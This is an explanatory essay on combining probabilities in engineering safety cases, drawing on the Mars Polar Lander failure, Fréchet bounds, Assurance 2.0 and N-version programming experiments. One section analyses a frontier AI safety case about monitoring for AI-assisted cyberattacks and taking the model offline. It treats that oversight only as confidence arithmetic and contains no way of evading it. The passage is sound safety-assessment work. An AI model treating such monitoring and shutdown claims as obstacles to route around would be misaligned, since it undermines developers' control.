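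Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. But the sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. In most of the tests that JPL reviewed, the false signal lasted long enough to count as a touchdown.

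The system requirements should have prevented this. They prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height that the project later changed to 40 metres. But they did not mention the false signals, and the software specification omitted the sentence about height. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors early, to keep the load on the processor steady.

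As a result, the software could record a touchdown when the legs unfolded and never clear the record. At 40 metres it checked for sensors that were stuck on, but the false signal had ended by then, so the sensors passed. The software would then have cut the engines because of the old record, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second.

The sensors behaved as the engineers who tested the legs knew they would. Read literally, the software also met its written specification, which called for a landing signal after two consecutive touchdown readings from any sensor that passed the check. The unit tests covered only the written software requirements, so they did not reveal the error. For the touchdown phase, the board judged the verification of the legs, the drop test and the landing stability adequate. It judged only the touchdown sensing, where the legs and the software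 interacted, inadequate.

The engineers nearly found the problem. A leg test in June 1997 showed the false signal two weeks before the programmers reviewed the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review. A year later, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

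The board called its evidence "compelling", but the lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out six other plausible causes. The software error itself is certain. It was discovered when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, but the engines shut down anyway.

### Interactions as claims

One reply to Leveson is that engineers can write a claim about an interaction and verify it like any other claim. For the lander, the missing claim was that no sensor reading from above 40 metres could shut down the engines. The board thought a unit test would have caught the error if protection against the false signals had been a software requirement.

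Contract-based design does this systematically. Each component's contract lists its assumptions about its surroundings and what it guarantees if they hold. Engineers then check that the other components' guarantees cover those assumptions. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) applies the idea to safety arguments and makes confidence in a conclusion depend on both the premises and the justification for the inference. In the warehouse, the steering contract would assume that no other controller turns the wheels, and engineers would see the conflict when they compared it with the obstacle-avoidance contract.

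This is a good reply for known interactions, and Leveson's method produces requirements that engineers can write as claims. But there are too many possible interactions to cover easily. Five controllers form ten pairs and 26 groups of two or more. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs and more than a million groups. Most of these groups never interact in a way that matters, but someone has to work out which ones do, and nobody can write a specific claim about an interaction they haven't thought of. A side-claim that the list of interactions is complete covers the rest in principle, but the evidence for it is usually that people searched and found nothing more.

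Listing an interaction is also not enough. Before the landing, a JPL team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail, and it included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the team was satisfied. The experts had identified the right claim, that the software would handle such a signal correctly, but they wrongly believed it.

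### Doubt about the decomposition

The manager therefore needs a way to include doubt about the decomposition in the system trust figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one in their work on catastrophic risks. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one also has to consider the case in which it isn't. Applied to the system claim, their formula is

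P(System) = P(System | valid) × P(valid) + P(System | not valid) × P(not valid),

where "valid" means that the decomposition is valid. Suppose the manager is 95% sure of the decomposition, gives the system claim a probability of 0.788 if it is valid, and gives it 0.5 if it is not. The figure is then

0.788 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.774.

The 0.5 is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit that this term is generally the hardest to estimate. Its value makes little difference here, since setting it to zero gives 0.749, the same as treating the side-claim as one more needed claim, and setting it to one gives 0.799. The calculation also assumes that the 0.788 is correct if the decomposition is valid, so the manager must not have already allowed for the same doubt in the component figures.

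The correction is small for a system like this one, which needs all its components: the doubt rises from 0.212 to 0.226. It is much larger for a system in which any one controller suffices. With the same 0.95 and 0.5, confidence in that system drops from 0.99999995 to 0.975, so the doubt grows by a factor of 500,000. Even if the manager were 99.9% sure of the decomposition, the doubt would be 10,000 times the original.

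Ord and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reported chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument for that estimate is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Extremely high confidence in a redundant system therefore depends almost entirely on how sure the assessor is of the decomposition.

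It is hard to say how sure anyone should be that a decomposition is correct. Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract scientific papers. The raw rate is about six in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. These rates are only a rough guide to safety arguments, but anyone who claims there is less than one chance in 1,000 that a decomposition is flawed ought to have a special reason.

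Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting the question into whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculations are correct. For the warehouse, the theory might include the physics of braking, and the model would be the structure formula with its list of claims. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99 for these three parts would multiply to about 0.95. Their examples of calculation errors include the one that led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

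A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If each of two independent arguments has a 5% chance of being flawed, there is a 0.25% chance that both are. Trials of the assembled vehicle can provide such an argument because they include interactions that nobody has listed, though only those that arise during the trials.

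## Combining by sum of doubts or by product

The manager has a probability for each component claim and a formula linking those claims to the system claim, but these don't determine a single figure for trust in the system. With steering at 0.95 and obstacle avoidance at 0.90, the probability that both claims are true could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90, depending on how much the two doubts overlap. The manager can calculate this range without assuming anything about the overlap, or can assume independence and multiply the two probabilities.

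### The sum of doubts

Take two claims with doubts *a* and *b*. Adding the doubts counts the cases in which both claims are false twice, so

P(at least one is false) = *a* + *b* − P(both are false) ≤ *a* + *b*.

Repeating the step with more claims shows that, for any number of claims, the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their doubts. This is Boole's inequality, or the union bound, which appeared under Bonferroni's name in the calculation of test bounds. The claim for an all-needed system can be false only if at least one component claim is false, so doubt about the system is at most the sum of the component doubts. For the warehouse vehicle, that sum is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.23, so confidence in the system is at least 0.77.

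To see what dependence does, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. The emergency-stop claim is false in one of them, the speed-limiter claim in two, the steering and supervisor claims in five each, and the obstacle-avoidance claim in ten. If no possibility contains more than one false claim, 23 of them contain a false claim and 77 are clean. If the other four claims are false only in possibilities where obstacle avoidance is false too, 90 are clean. No arrangement gives fewer than 77 or more than 90. For *n* claims with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the general interval is

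max(0, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all are true) ≤ min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

George Boole published limits of this kind in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935, so they are usually called Fréchet bounds.

The lower end is more reliable than the upper end, because the warehouse vehicle can be safe even when a component claim is false. The vehicle's true figure could therefore be above 0.90.

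An any-one-suffices system fails only if every component claim is false, which cannot be more probable than the least doubtful claim being false. The matching interval is

max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) ≤ P(at least one is true) ≤ min(1, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ).

For the five controllers, it runs from 0.99 to 1. In a mixed structure, the manager can apply the two intervals one bracket at a time. The table shows the results for the no-contact claim, Speed ∧ Steer ∧ Avoid, and the no-injury claim, Speed ∧ Steer ∧ (Avoid ∨ Stop), assuming each formula is exact.

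| System claim | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five needed | 0.77 | 0.788 | 0.90 |
| No contact | 0.83 | 0.838 | 0.90 |
| No injury | 0.92 | 0.930 | 0.95 |
| Any one suffices | 0.99 | 0.99999995 | 1 |

A manager who requires confidence of 0.9 can accept the no-injury claim without knowing how the doubts depend on each other, because confidence in that claim is 0.92 even in the worst case. The no-contact claim reaches 0.9 only if all the doubt about speed and steering falls inside the doubt about obstacle avoidance, and the manager should not assume that it does.

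Working bracket by bracket is always valid, but the interval can be wider than necessary when a claim appears more than once in the formula. For the three voting obstacle detectors, each held at 0.90, the probability that both claims in a given pair are true is at least 0.80, so the bracket method gives at least 0.80 for the system. Counting failures directly raises this lower bound to 0.85. The vote fails only when two or more detectors' claims are false, so every failure is counted in at least two of the three doubts. The doubts total 0.30, so the probability of failure is at most half that, or 0.15.

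The sum of doubts stops being informative when there are many components. For a system that needs all *n* components, the lower bound on confidence is zero whenever the mean component confidence is at or below 1 − 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.80 for five components, 0.95 for twenty and 0.99 for a hundred. So if a system needs a hundred controllers, each verified to 99%, the lower bound is zero. This means that the component figures don't rule out zero confidence in the system, not that the system claim is probably false. If the hundred claims were independent, confidence in the system would be the product of the component confidences, 0.37.

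### The product rule and the chain rule

For two claims, as before, P(A ∧ B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Treating A ∧ B as a single claim and adding C gives

P(A ∧ B ∧ C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A ∧ B),

and further claims extend it in the same way. This is the chain rule. It holds for any claims, in any order, however they depend on one another. When the claims are independent, each conditional probability equals the plain component confidence, and the chain rule becomes the product rule. Each claim must be independent of all the earlier ones taken together, and checking the claims two at a time doesn't establish that.

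For the five controllers, the product is only 0.018 above the lower bound, because small doubts overlap very little under independence. Two independent doubts of 0.05 overlap with a probability of 0.0025, so adding them is nearly right. When the total doubt is small, assuming independence in an all-needed system therefore can't make the confidence figure much too high, though it can make it much too low. In an any-one-suffices system, the assumption can greatly understate the doubt. The doubt is 0.00000005 under independence, but without that assumption it could be as high as 0.01, which is 200,000 times as much. The assumption therefore needs the most evidence in this kind of system.

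If the claims are dependent, the manager needs conditional probabilities. Suppose steering and obstacle avoidance share a camera, and the assessors judge that obstacle avoidance has a 0.93 chance of meeting its requirement if steering meets its own. The probability that both meet their requirements is 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.884, compared with 0.855 if the two were independent. If the other three claims are independent of these two and of each other, the probability that all five claims hold rises from 0.788 to 0.814.

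The plain confidences limit the conditional figure. The probability that both claims hold is between 0.85 and 0.90, so dividing by 0.95 puts P(Avoid | Steer) between 0.895 and 0.947. An assessor who gave 0.99 would contradict the original 0.90, because the probability that both claims hold would then be 0.94. These limits are a useful check on experts who find it hard to imagine one claim being true while they judge another.

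### Factoring out a shared assumption

Often the dependence has an identifiable source. Suppose three controllers use the same floor map, and none can meet its requirement if the map is wrong. The assessors are 95% confident that the map is right and 90% confident in each controller's claim, a figure that already includes the doubt about the map. Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.90³, or about 0.73, but this counts the doubt about the map three times.

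To count it once, divide it out of each figure. Since 0.90 = 0.95 × P(claim | map right), each claim has a probability of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, if the map is right. Assuming the three claims are otherwise independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95 × 0.947³ ≈ 0.81.

In general, if an assumption is held with confidence *s*, the manager divides the product of the *n* confidences by *s* to the power *n* − 1. None of these confidences can exceed *s*, so the emergency stop, at 0.99, cannot depend entirely on an assumption held at 0.95. If someone claims it does, one of the two figures is wrong.

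The result depends on whether each team's 0.90 allows for doubt about the map. If each team assumed the map was right, its 0.90 is conditional on that, and the combined figure is 0.95 × 0.90³, or about 0.69. The same three figures can lead to 0.69, 0.73 or 0.81, so the manager has to ask each team whether it allowed for that doubt.

The calculation also changes if a controller might work despite a bad map. Then the manager has to add the case in which the map is wrong:

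P(all hold) = P(map right) × P(all hold | map right) + P(map wrong) × P(all hold | map wrong).

Suppose each controller still has an even chance of meeting its requirement with a bad map, independently of the others. For each controller's overall probability to stay at 0.90, its probability with a good map must be about 0.921, and the combined figure is then about 0.75. The shared map matters less when the controllers can still meet their requirements with a bad one.

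If any one of the three controllers could keep the vehicle safe, sharing a map would increase the doubt in the system. Three independent doubts of 0.10 multiply to 0.001. If all three controllers depend completely on the same map, the doubt is just over 0.05, about fifty times as large. Adding more controllers that use that map cannot bring it below 0.05, the doubt in the map itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby factor side-claims out of an argument in the same way, though they expect a side-claim usually to have no effect on the subclaims. For tangled dependencies they recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which, with software to do the chain-rule arithmetic. In their example, the specification shapes both a program and the oracle that judges its tests. A mistake in the specification can make both wrong, so the program may pass its tests.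 The diagram shows this dependence, which a tree of claims would hide. They admit that the probabilities in their network were "plucked from the air", and they think it is mainly useful for making people consider how the claims depend on each other.

### Accepting claims one at a time

Project teams often avoid this arithmetic by signing off a claim once it passes some threshold and then treating it as settled. Two philosophical puzzles from around 1960 show how this can go wrong.

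In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and a person accepts any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the person accepts of each one that it will lose. If they also accept whatever follows from combining the claims they accept, they have to accept that no ticket will win, although they know that one will.

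The sum of doubts gives exactly the right answer for the lottery. The 1,000 doubts of 0.001 add up to 1, and they never overlap because only one ticket can win, so the confidence that all the tickets lose is zero. Multiplying the confidences would give 0.37 for something impossible. The product rule therefore overstates confidence when one claim being false makes the others more likely to be true.

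David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) is closer to engineering than the lottery paradox. An author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that some mistakes surely remain. These beliefs all seem reasonable, although they can't all be true. Unlike the claims that each lottery ticket will lose, the statements in the book could all be true. But if there are 300 independent statements and the author gives each a probability of 0.99, the chance that the book has no errors is about 5%. Similarly, an engineer can believe each of 300 well-supported claims in a safety argument and still doubt the argument as a whole, without assigning inconsistent probabilities.

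Kyburg's solution was to give up the principle that someone who accepts two claims must also accept their conjunction. Most probabilists prefer to give up acceptance itself and say only that each claim is very probable. The manager doesn't have to choose between these views, because under both, approving every part is not enough to approve the vehicle. All five warehouse controllers meet a threshold of 0.9, but the product of their confidences, which applies when all five are needed, is 0.788.

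The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. He defined the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability, which is the same quantity as doubt here. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and by Boole's inequality the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The theorem covers every valid argument, so it applies to mixed systems as well as to all-needed ones.

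The sum of doubts also lets the manager set targets. With five premises, keeping each doubt to at most 0.02 guarantees a system doubt of at most 0.10. The manager can also divide the 0.10 unequally, allowing more doubt for the parts that are hardest to verify. On the warehouse vehicle, the doubt about obstacle avoidance alone uses up the whole 0.10.

Adams also gives a tighter limit for arguments that still work without some of their premises. It divides each premise's uncertainty by the size of the smallest group, including that premise, whose removal would break the argument, and adds the results. The argument from the three voting detectors still works if one is removed but not if two are, so the limit is half of 0.30, or 0.15, which matches the direct count.

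### How Assurance 2.0 uses the two rules

Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their advice about both rules. In their 2020 paper, they multiply confidences when the argument steps are deductive and the subclaims are independent, and use Bayesian networks when the subclaims are dependent. For steps that aren't deductive, they describe the sum of doubts as sound but often very conservative. That is true only if the sum includes the doubt about the step itself, because Adams's theorem requires a valid argument. If the subclaims merely suggest the main claim, the main claim can be false even when every subclaim is certain.

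They also consider confidence expressed in words, and suggest that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" might be a "medium". For rough experiments they set "high" at 95%. The product is then 0.46 for 15 claims and 0.28 for 25, which may be too low to call "medium".

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, keep the separate check of soundness and use probabilities mainly for less critical systems. The soundness check accepts a claim as a premise once its evidence crosses a threshold. On its own, this check would be open to the lottery paradox, because each claim could pass while the doubts accumulated. The separate probability calculation shows the accumulated doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also check whether the minor doubts that developers leave unresolved add up. Their 2025 report says that ten undecided results from an automatic code checker might be acceptable,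 but a hundred would not be.

By 2025 they no longer recommended either rule for general use. Both give very low figures at the top of a large argument, and the argument's shape has almost no effect on either result. In the newer method, assessors first ask why a step has several subclaims. If each subclaim builds on the one before, they use the chain rule. If the subclaims are independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion, they multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the sum of doubts gives an overall confidence of 0.55, the product rule gives 0.612, the chain rule gives 0.761 (with the conditional figures in their example), and multiplying the doubts gives 0.997.

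One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, supports it with 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence in a side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, which lowers it to about 89.5%. They take this as a sign that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak.

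But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and a second piece of supporting evidence shouldn't make anyone less confident. The lower end of the any-one-suffices interval is the larger of the two confidences, so the figure should be at least 95% even if the methods share every flaw. When the side-claim concerns only independence, the manager should average over the cases where it is true and where it is false, which gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 99%. Multiplying by the confidence in the side-claim makes sense only if the whole argument fails without it.

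### The seven-part safety case

Steve Barrett and colleagues tried both of the older rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They took a piece of an argument that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable risk of helping with cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims support it:

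- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims has a probability based on its evidence, plus a side-claim about how that evidence applies. A further side-claim covers the split into three subclaims, which makes seven figures in all. For illustration, the group assumed evidence-based probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 and added figures for the side-claims. The product was about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative result, so they rounded it up to zero.

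Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95%. With seven equal figures *p*, the sum of doubts requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, which gives *p* = 0.9929. The product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, which gives *p* = 0.9927. Both round to 99.3%. The rules nearly agree because the doubts are small and their overlaps are negligible. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that such confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about future events. They also point out that a full safety case has many more parts and that 95% may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

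The 99.3% follows from the number of claims and the target, so it would be the same for any seven claims and does not measure any AI system. The study adds the judgement that nobody is likely to support claims like these so strongly, which seems reasonable for the claim about detecting *every* new type of attack.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The calculation treats all the claims as necessary, equally important and independent, but monitoring, updating and shutdown may depend on the same budget and staff, so the claims about them may not be independent. They leave open whether arguments with several lines of support would do better, and whether including a probability in the safety claim itself would help. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to adjust the results by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments subjective and hard to reproduce. They also mistakenly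 list independence as an assumption behind the sum of doubts, since Boole's inequality holds without it.

Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed the example using confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three subclaims, after allowing for each subclaim's side-claims. The product is 21.8%, which they argue is exact because the wording already makes the later subclaims conditional on the earlier ones. For example, an update "within five days of detection" presupposes a detection. This is a fair reading, but the product is exact only if the assessors had the same condition in mind. Staff might update the safety case promptly after a late detection, and an assessor who included such cases would be judging a different probability from the one the chain rule needs.

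### The multiple stage fallacy

Barrett and colleagues also noticed that adding any uncertain claim lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case tends to get a worse figure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, calls the general problem the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes someone listing many stages that an outcome has to pass through, giving each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. It argues that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen.

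In the main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had six stages to pass and at best an even chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave 75%.

Arbital attributes such errors mainly to three causes. People multiply plain probabilities when they need conditional ones, or don't revise their views enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They overlook other routes to the outcome that make some stages unnecessary. They also prefer assigning moderate probabilities to each stage, so a long enough list drives the product towards zero, and a sceptic has a motive to make the list longer. Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and concludes that people should not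 use it at all.

That conclusion is too strong. The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities for stages that are all necessary gives the correct answer, however many stages there are. Any error must come from the probabilities or the list of stages. The Silver example is also weaker evidence than it looks. A single nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, as Arbital partly concedes. The comparison of 25% with 75% is better evidence, but by March traders had seven months of news besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, so some of the gap may reflect information that no one could have had in August.

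In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defends his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which Yudkowsky had called an "egregious" case of the fallacy. He answers that he did use conditional probabilities and saw no serious alternative route to revival. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages succeeding, and admits that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he objects that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, and he gives the conversion funnel as a counterexample. A business estimates what share of people will complete each step towards, say, a purchase, then multiplies the shares. This works fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate.

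The funnel shows that the arithmetic works when the inputs are good. A business can count how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, so its figures are already conditional, and it has many cases to count. Assessors of a one-off safety claim usually have neither conditional figures nor many cases, so the funnel example is less reassuring for them.

Multiplication amplifies any consistent bias, in either direction. Suppose a system needs twenty independent parts, each with a true chance of 0.99 of meeting its requirement. Cautious assessors who put each chance at 0.95 would report 0.36 for the system, when the right figure is 0.82. Overconfident assessors who say 0.99 when the true chance is 0.95 would report 0.82 instead of 0.36. Yudkowsky's criticism assumes that people's estimates lean towards the middle, but the opposite bias is at least as plausible for a vehicle's developers,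 who want it approved.

His point about unnecessary stages does apply to the seven-day safety case. If detection takes two days and the update takes three, the developer can still have the model offline within the week, even though the claim about detection is false. The three subclaims are together sufficient for the main claim but not necessary, so multiplying their probabilities understates the probability of the main claim, even if the conditional probabilities are perfect. An assessor could avoid the problem by estimating the distribution of the total time.

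An assessor can check for the bias towards the middle by judging a claim both as a whole and in parts. Suppose the assessor gives the whole claim 0.90, then splits it into ten independent, equally doubtful parts that are all necessary. Each part should get about 0.99. If the assessor gives each part 0.95 instead, the product is 0.60, which conflicts with the first judgement. The arithmetic doesn't show which judgement to change. Splitting the claim may have revealed problems that the first judgement missed, or the assessor may have chosen 0.95 for each part just because it felt safe.

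A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, describes the reverse of this error. When any one of several events is enough, slightly overestimating the probability of each moves the combined result towards certainty. A designer who lists ten independent backups at 0.50 each gets a combined confidence of 0.999. If each backup really deserves 0.20, the combined confidence should be 0.89, and the doubt is about a hundred times as large as the designer thinks. Without independence, a confidence of 0.50 in each backup guarantees a combined confidence of only 0.50.

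## Testing whether components fail together

Whether ten backups are better than one depends on how often they fail together, and nobody can calculate that from their separate confidence figures. The evidence has to come from records of the components facing the same demands, or from knowledge of how engineers built them. Failure records give the chance that a component fails on its next demand, and only indirectly the chance that its claim is true.

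### The size and direction of the error

Suppose two channels, meaning components that can each do the same job, both work on 95% of demands. If they fail independently, they fail together on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of demands. Correlation measures how far the real pair departs from this. It is 0 when the channels fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. For two channels with the same failure probability *p* and a correlation of ρ,

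P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.3, the probability that both channels fail is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or 6.7 times the 0.0025 expected if they failed independently. When one channel fails, the other also fails about a third of the time, instead of one time in twenty.

Each channel still fails on 5% of demands, so when more failures coincide, more demands have no failure. The probability that both channels work therefore rises by the same 0.01425.

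| Correlation | Both fail | Confidence if both are needed | Confidence if either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.9975 |
| 0.1 | 0.00725 | 0.90725 | 0.99275 |
| 0.3 | 0.01675 | 0.91675 | 0.98325 |
| 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.931 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the system needs both channels, multiplying as if they fail independently gives 0.9025 instead of the correct 0.91675, a small error on the cautious side. If one working channel is enough, assuming independence makes the system look far safer than it is. A negative correlation reverses both errors, but for these channels the correlation cannot go below about −0.05, the point at which they never fail together.

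The factor, 6.7 in this example, grows as the channels become more reliable. When failures are rare, *p*² is tiny, so the probability that both channels fail is close to ρ*p*. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000, again with a correlation of 0.3, fail together on about three demands in 10,000, which is about 300 times the product of their failure probabilities.

Correlation is also hard to judge when the channels fail at different rates. Suppose we treat the doubts about the warehouse vehicle's components, 0.10 for obstacle avoidance and 0.01 for the emergency stop, as failure probabilities. The two can't fail together more often than the emergency stop fails, so the correlation between their failures can't exceed about 0.302. A correlation of 0.3, which sounds moderate, would therefore mean that the emergency stop almost never fails unless obstacle avoidance has failed too.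 An assessor will probably get a more sensible answer by asking how likely one channel is to fail when the other already has.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where designers install three copies of a part so that the system still works if one wears out. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using a pair to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Some advocates hoped voting would let engineers test each program less.

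All of this relied on separately written programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. An earlier study had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification before handing it out.

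Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

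Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so luck can't explain it.

Some pairs of programs departed from independence much more than others. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on, although their separate failure rates predict less than one shared failure if they fail independently. The least reliable program shared 15 failures with another Virginia program, where independence predicts 11. An average over all the pairs would have described neither case well.

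About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees, not only when an angle is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than to the specification. Programs that shared a fault did not always fail together. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

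Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected for years afterwards. They argued that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, which had stricter rules, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

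In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that independence is a property of failures, so counting identical faults doesn't test it. Many of the faults that caused coincident failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA papers gave no failure rates, so nobody could compare the results. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which Knight and Leveson thought made the programs almost identical in design. This is one side's account of a bad-tempered dispute, but they are right that counting identical faults doesn't test independence.

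*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a loose replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the results also led to rejection of the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, single programs failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average and sets of three on 0.00004, which is about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the published rates imply that sets of three would have failed on about 0.000001 of inputs, more than 600 times better than single programs. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.006 to 0.0002, but with independent failures it would have fallen to 0.0001 or lower. Dependence therefore seems to reduce the benefit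 of voting by very different amounts in different projects, and no standard correction would have suited both. All the programmers in these experiments were students writing short programs, so the numbers may not carry over to industrial software. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for their one problem, and that nobody should count on N-version programming for extremely high reliability.

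Experiments like this can reject independence much more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands. After 3,000 demands without a joint failure, the 95% upper bound on their joint failure rate is about one in 1,000. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million demands without a joint failure, as many as testing the pair as one system would take. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for ultra-reliable software, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

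### Why separately written programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the students' programs could fail together even if the students hadn't copied from each other or from the same textbook. This can happen if some demands are harder than others.

Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and that each program independently has a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the rest. Two programs then both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of all demands. A single program fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all demands, so the product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate.

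The programs in this example are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know which demand has arrived, one program's failure doesn't change how likely the other is to fail. Until we know the demand, one program's failure gives us more reason to expect the other to fail, because it suggests that the demand is a hard one.

In general, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given demand. It varies from demand to demand, and its average E(θ) is the failure rate of a single program. For two independently developed programs,

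P(both fail) = E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

The variance can't be negative, so under this model the joint failure rate of two such programs is, on average, never lower than the product of their individual failure rates, and it equals the product only if every demand is equally hard. In the example, the variance is 0.0009 and the correlation between the failures is only 0.09, but that is enough to make the joint failure rate ten times what it would be if the failures were independent.

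Adding a third program cuts the chance that every program fails by a factor of ten, to 0.0001, whereas the product rule would give a factor of a hundred. A majority vote among the three fails on 0.0028 of demands, compared with 0.01 for one program. Voting increases the chance of failure on a demand so hard that most programs get it wrong. If each program has a 0.6 chance of failing on such a demand, the majority of three fails with a probability of 0.648.

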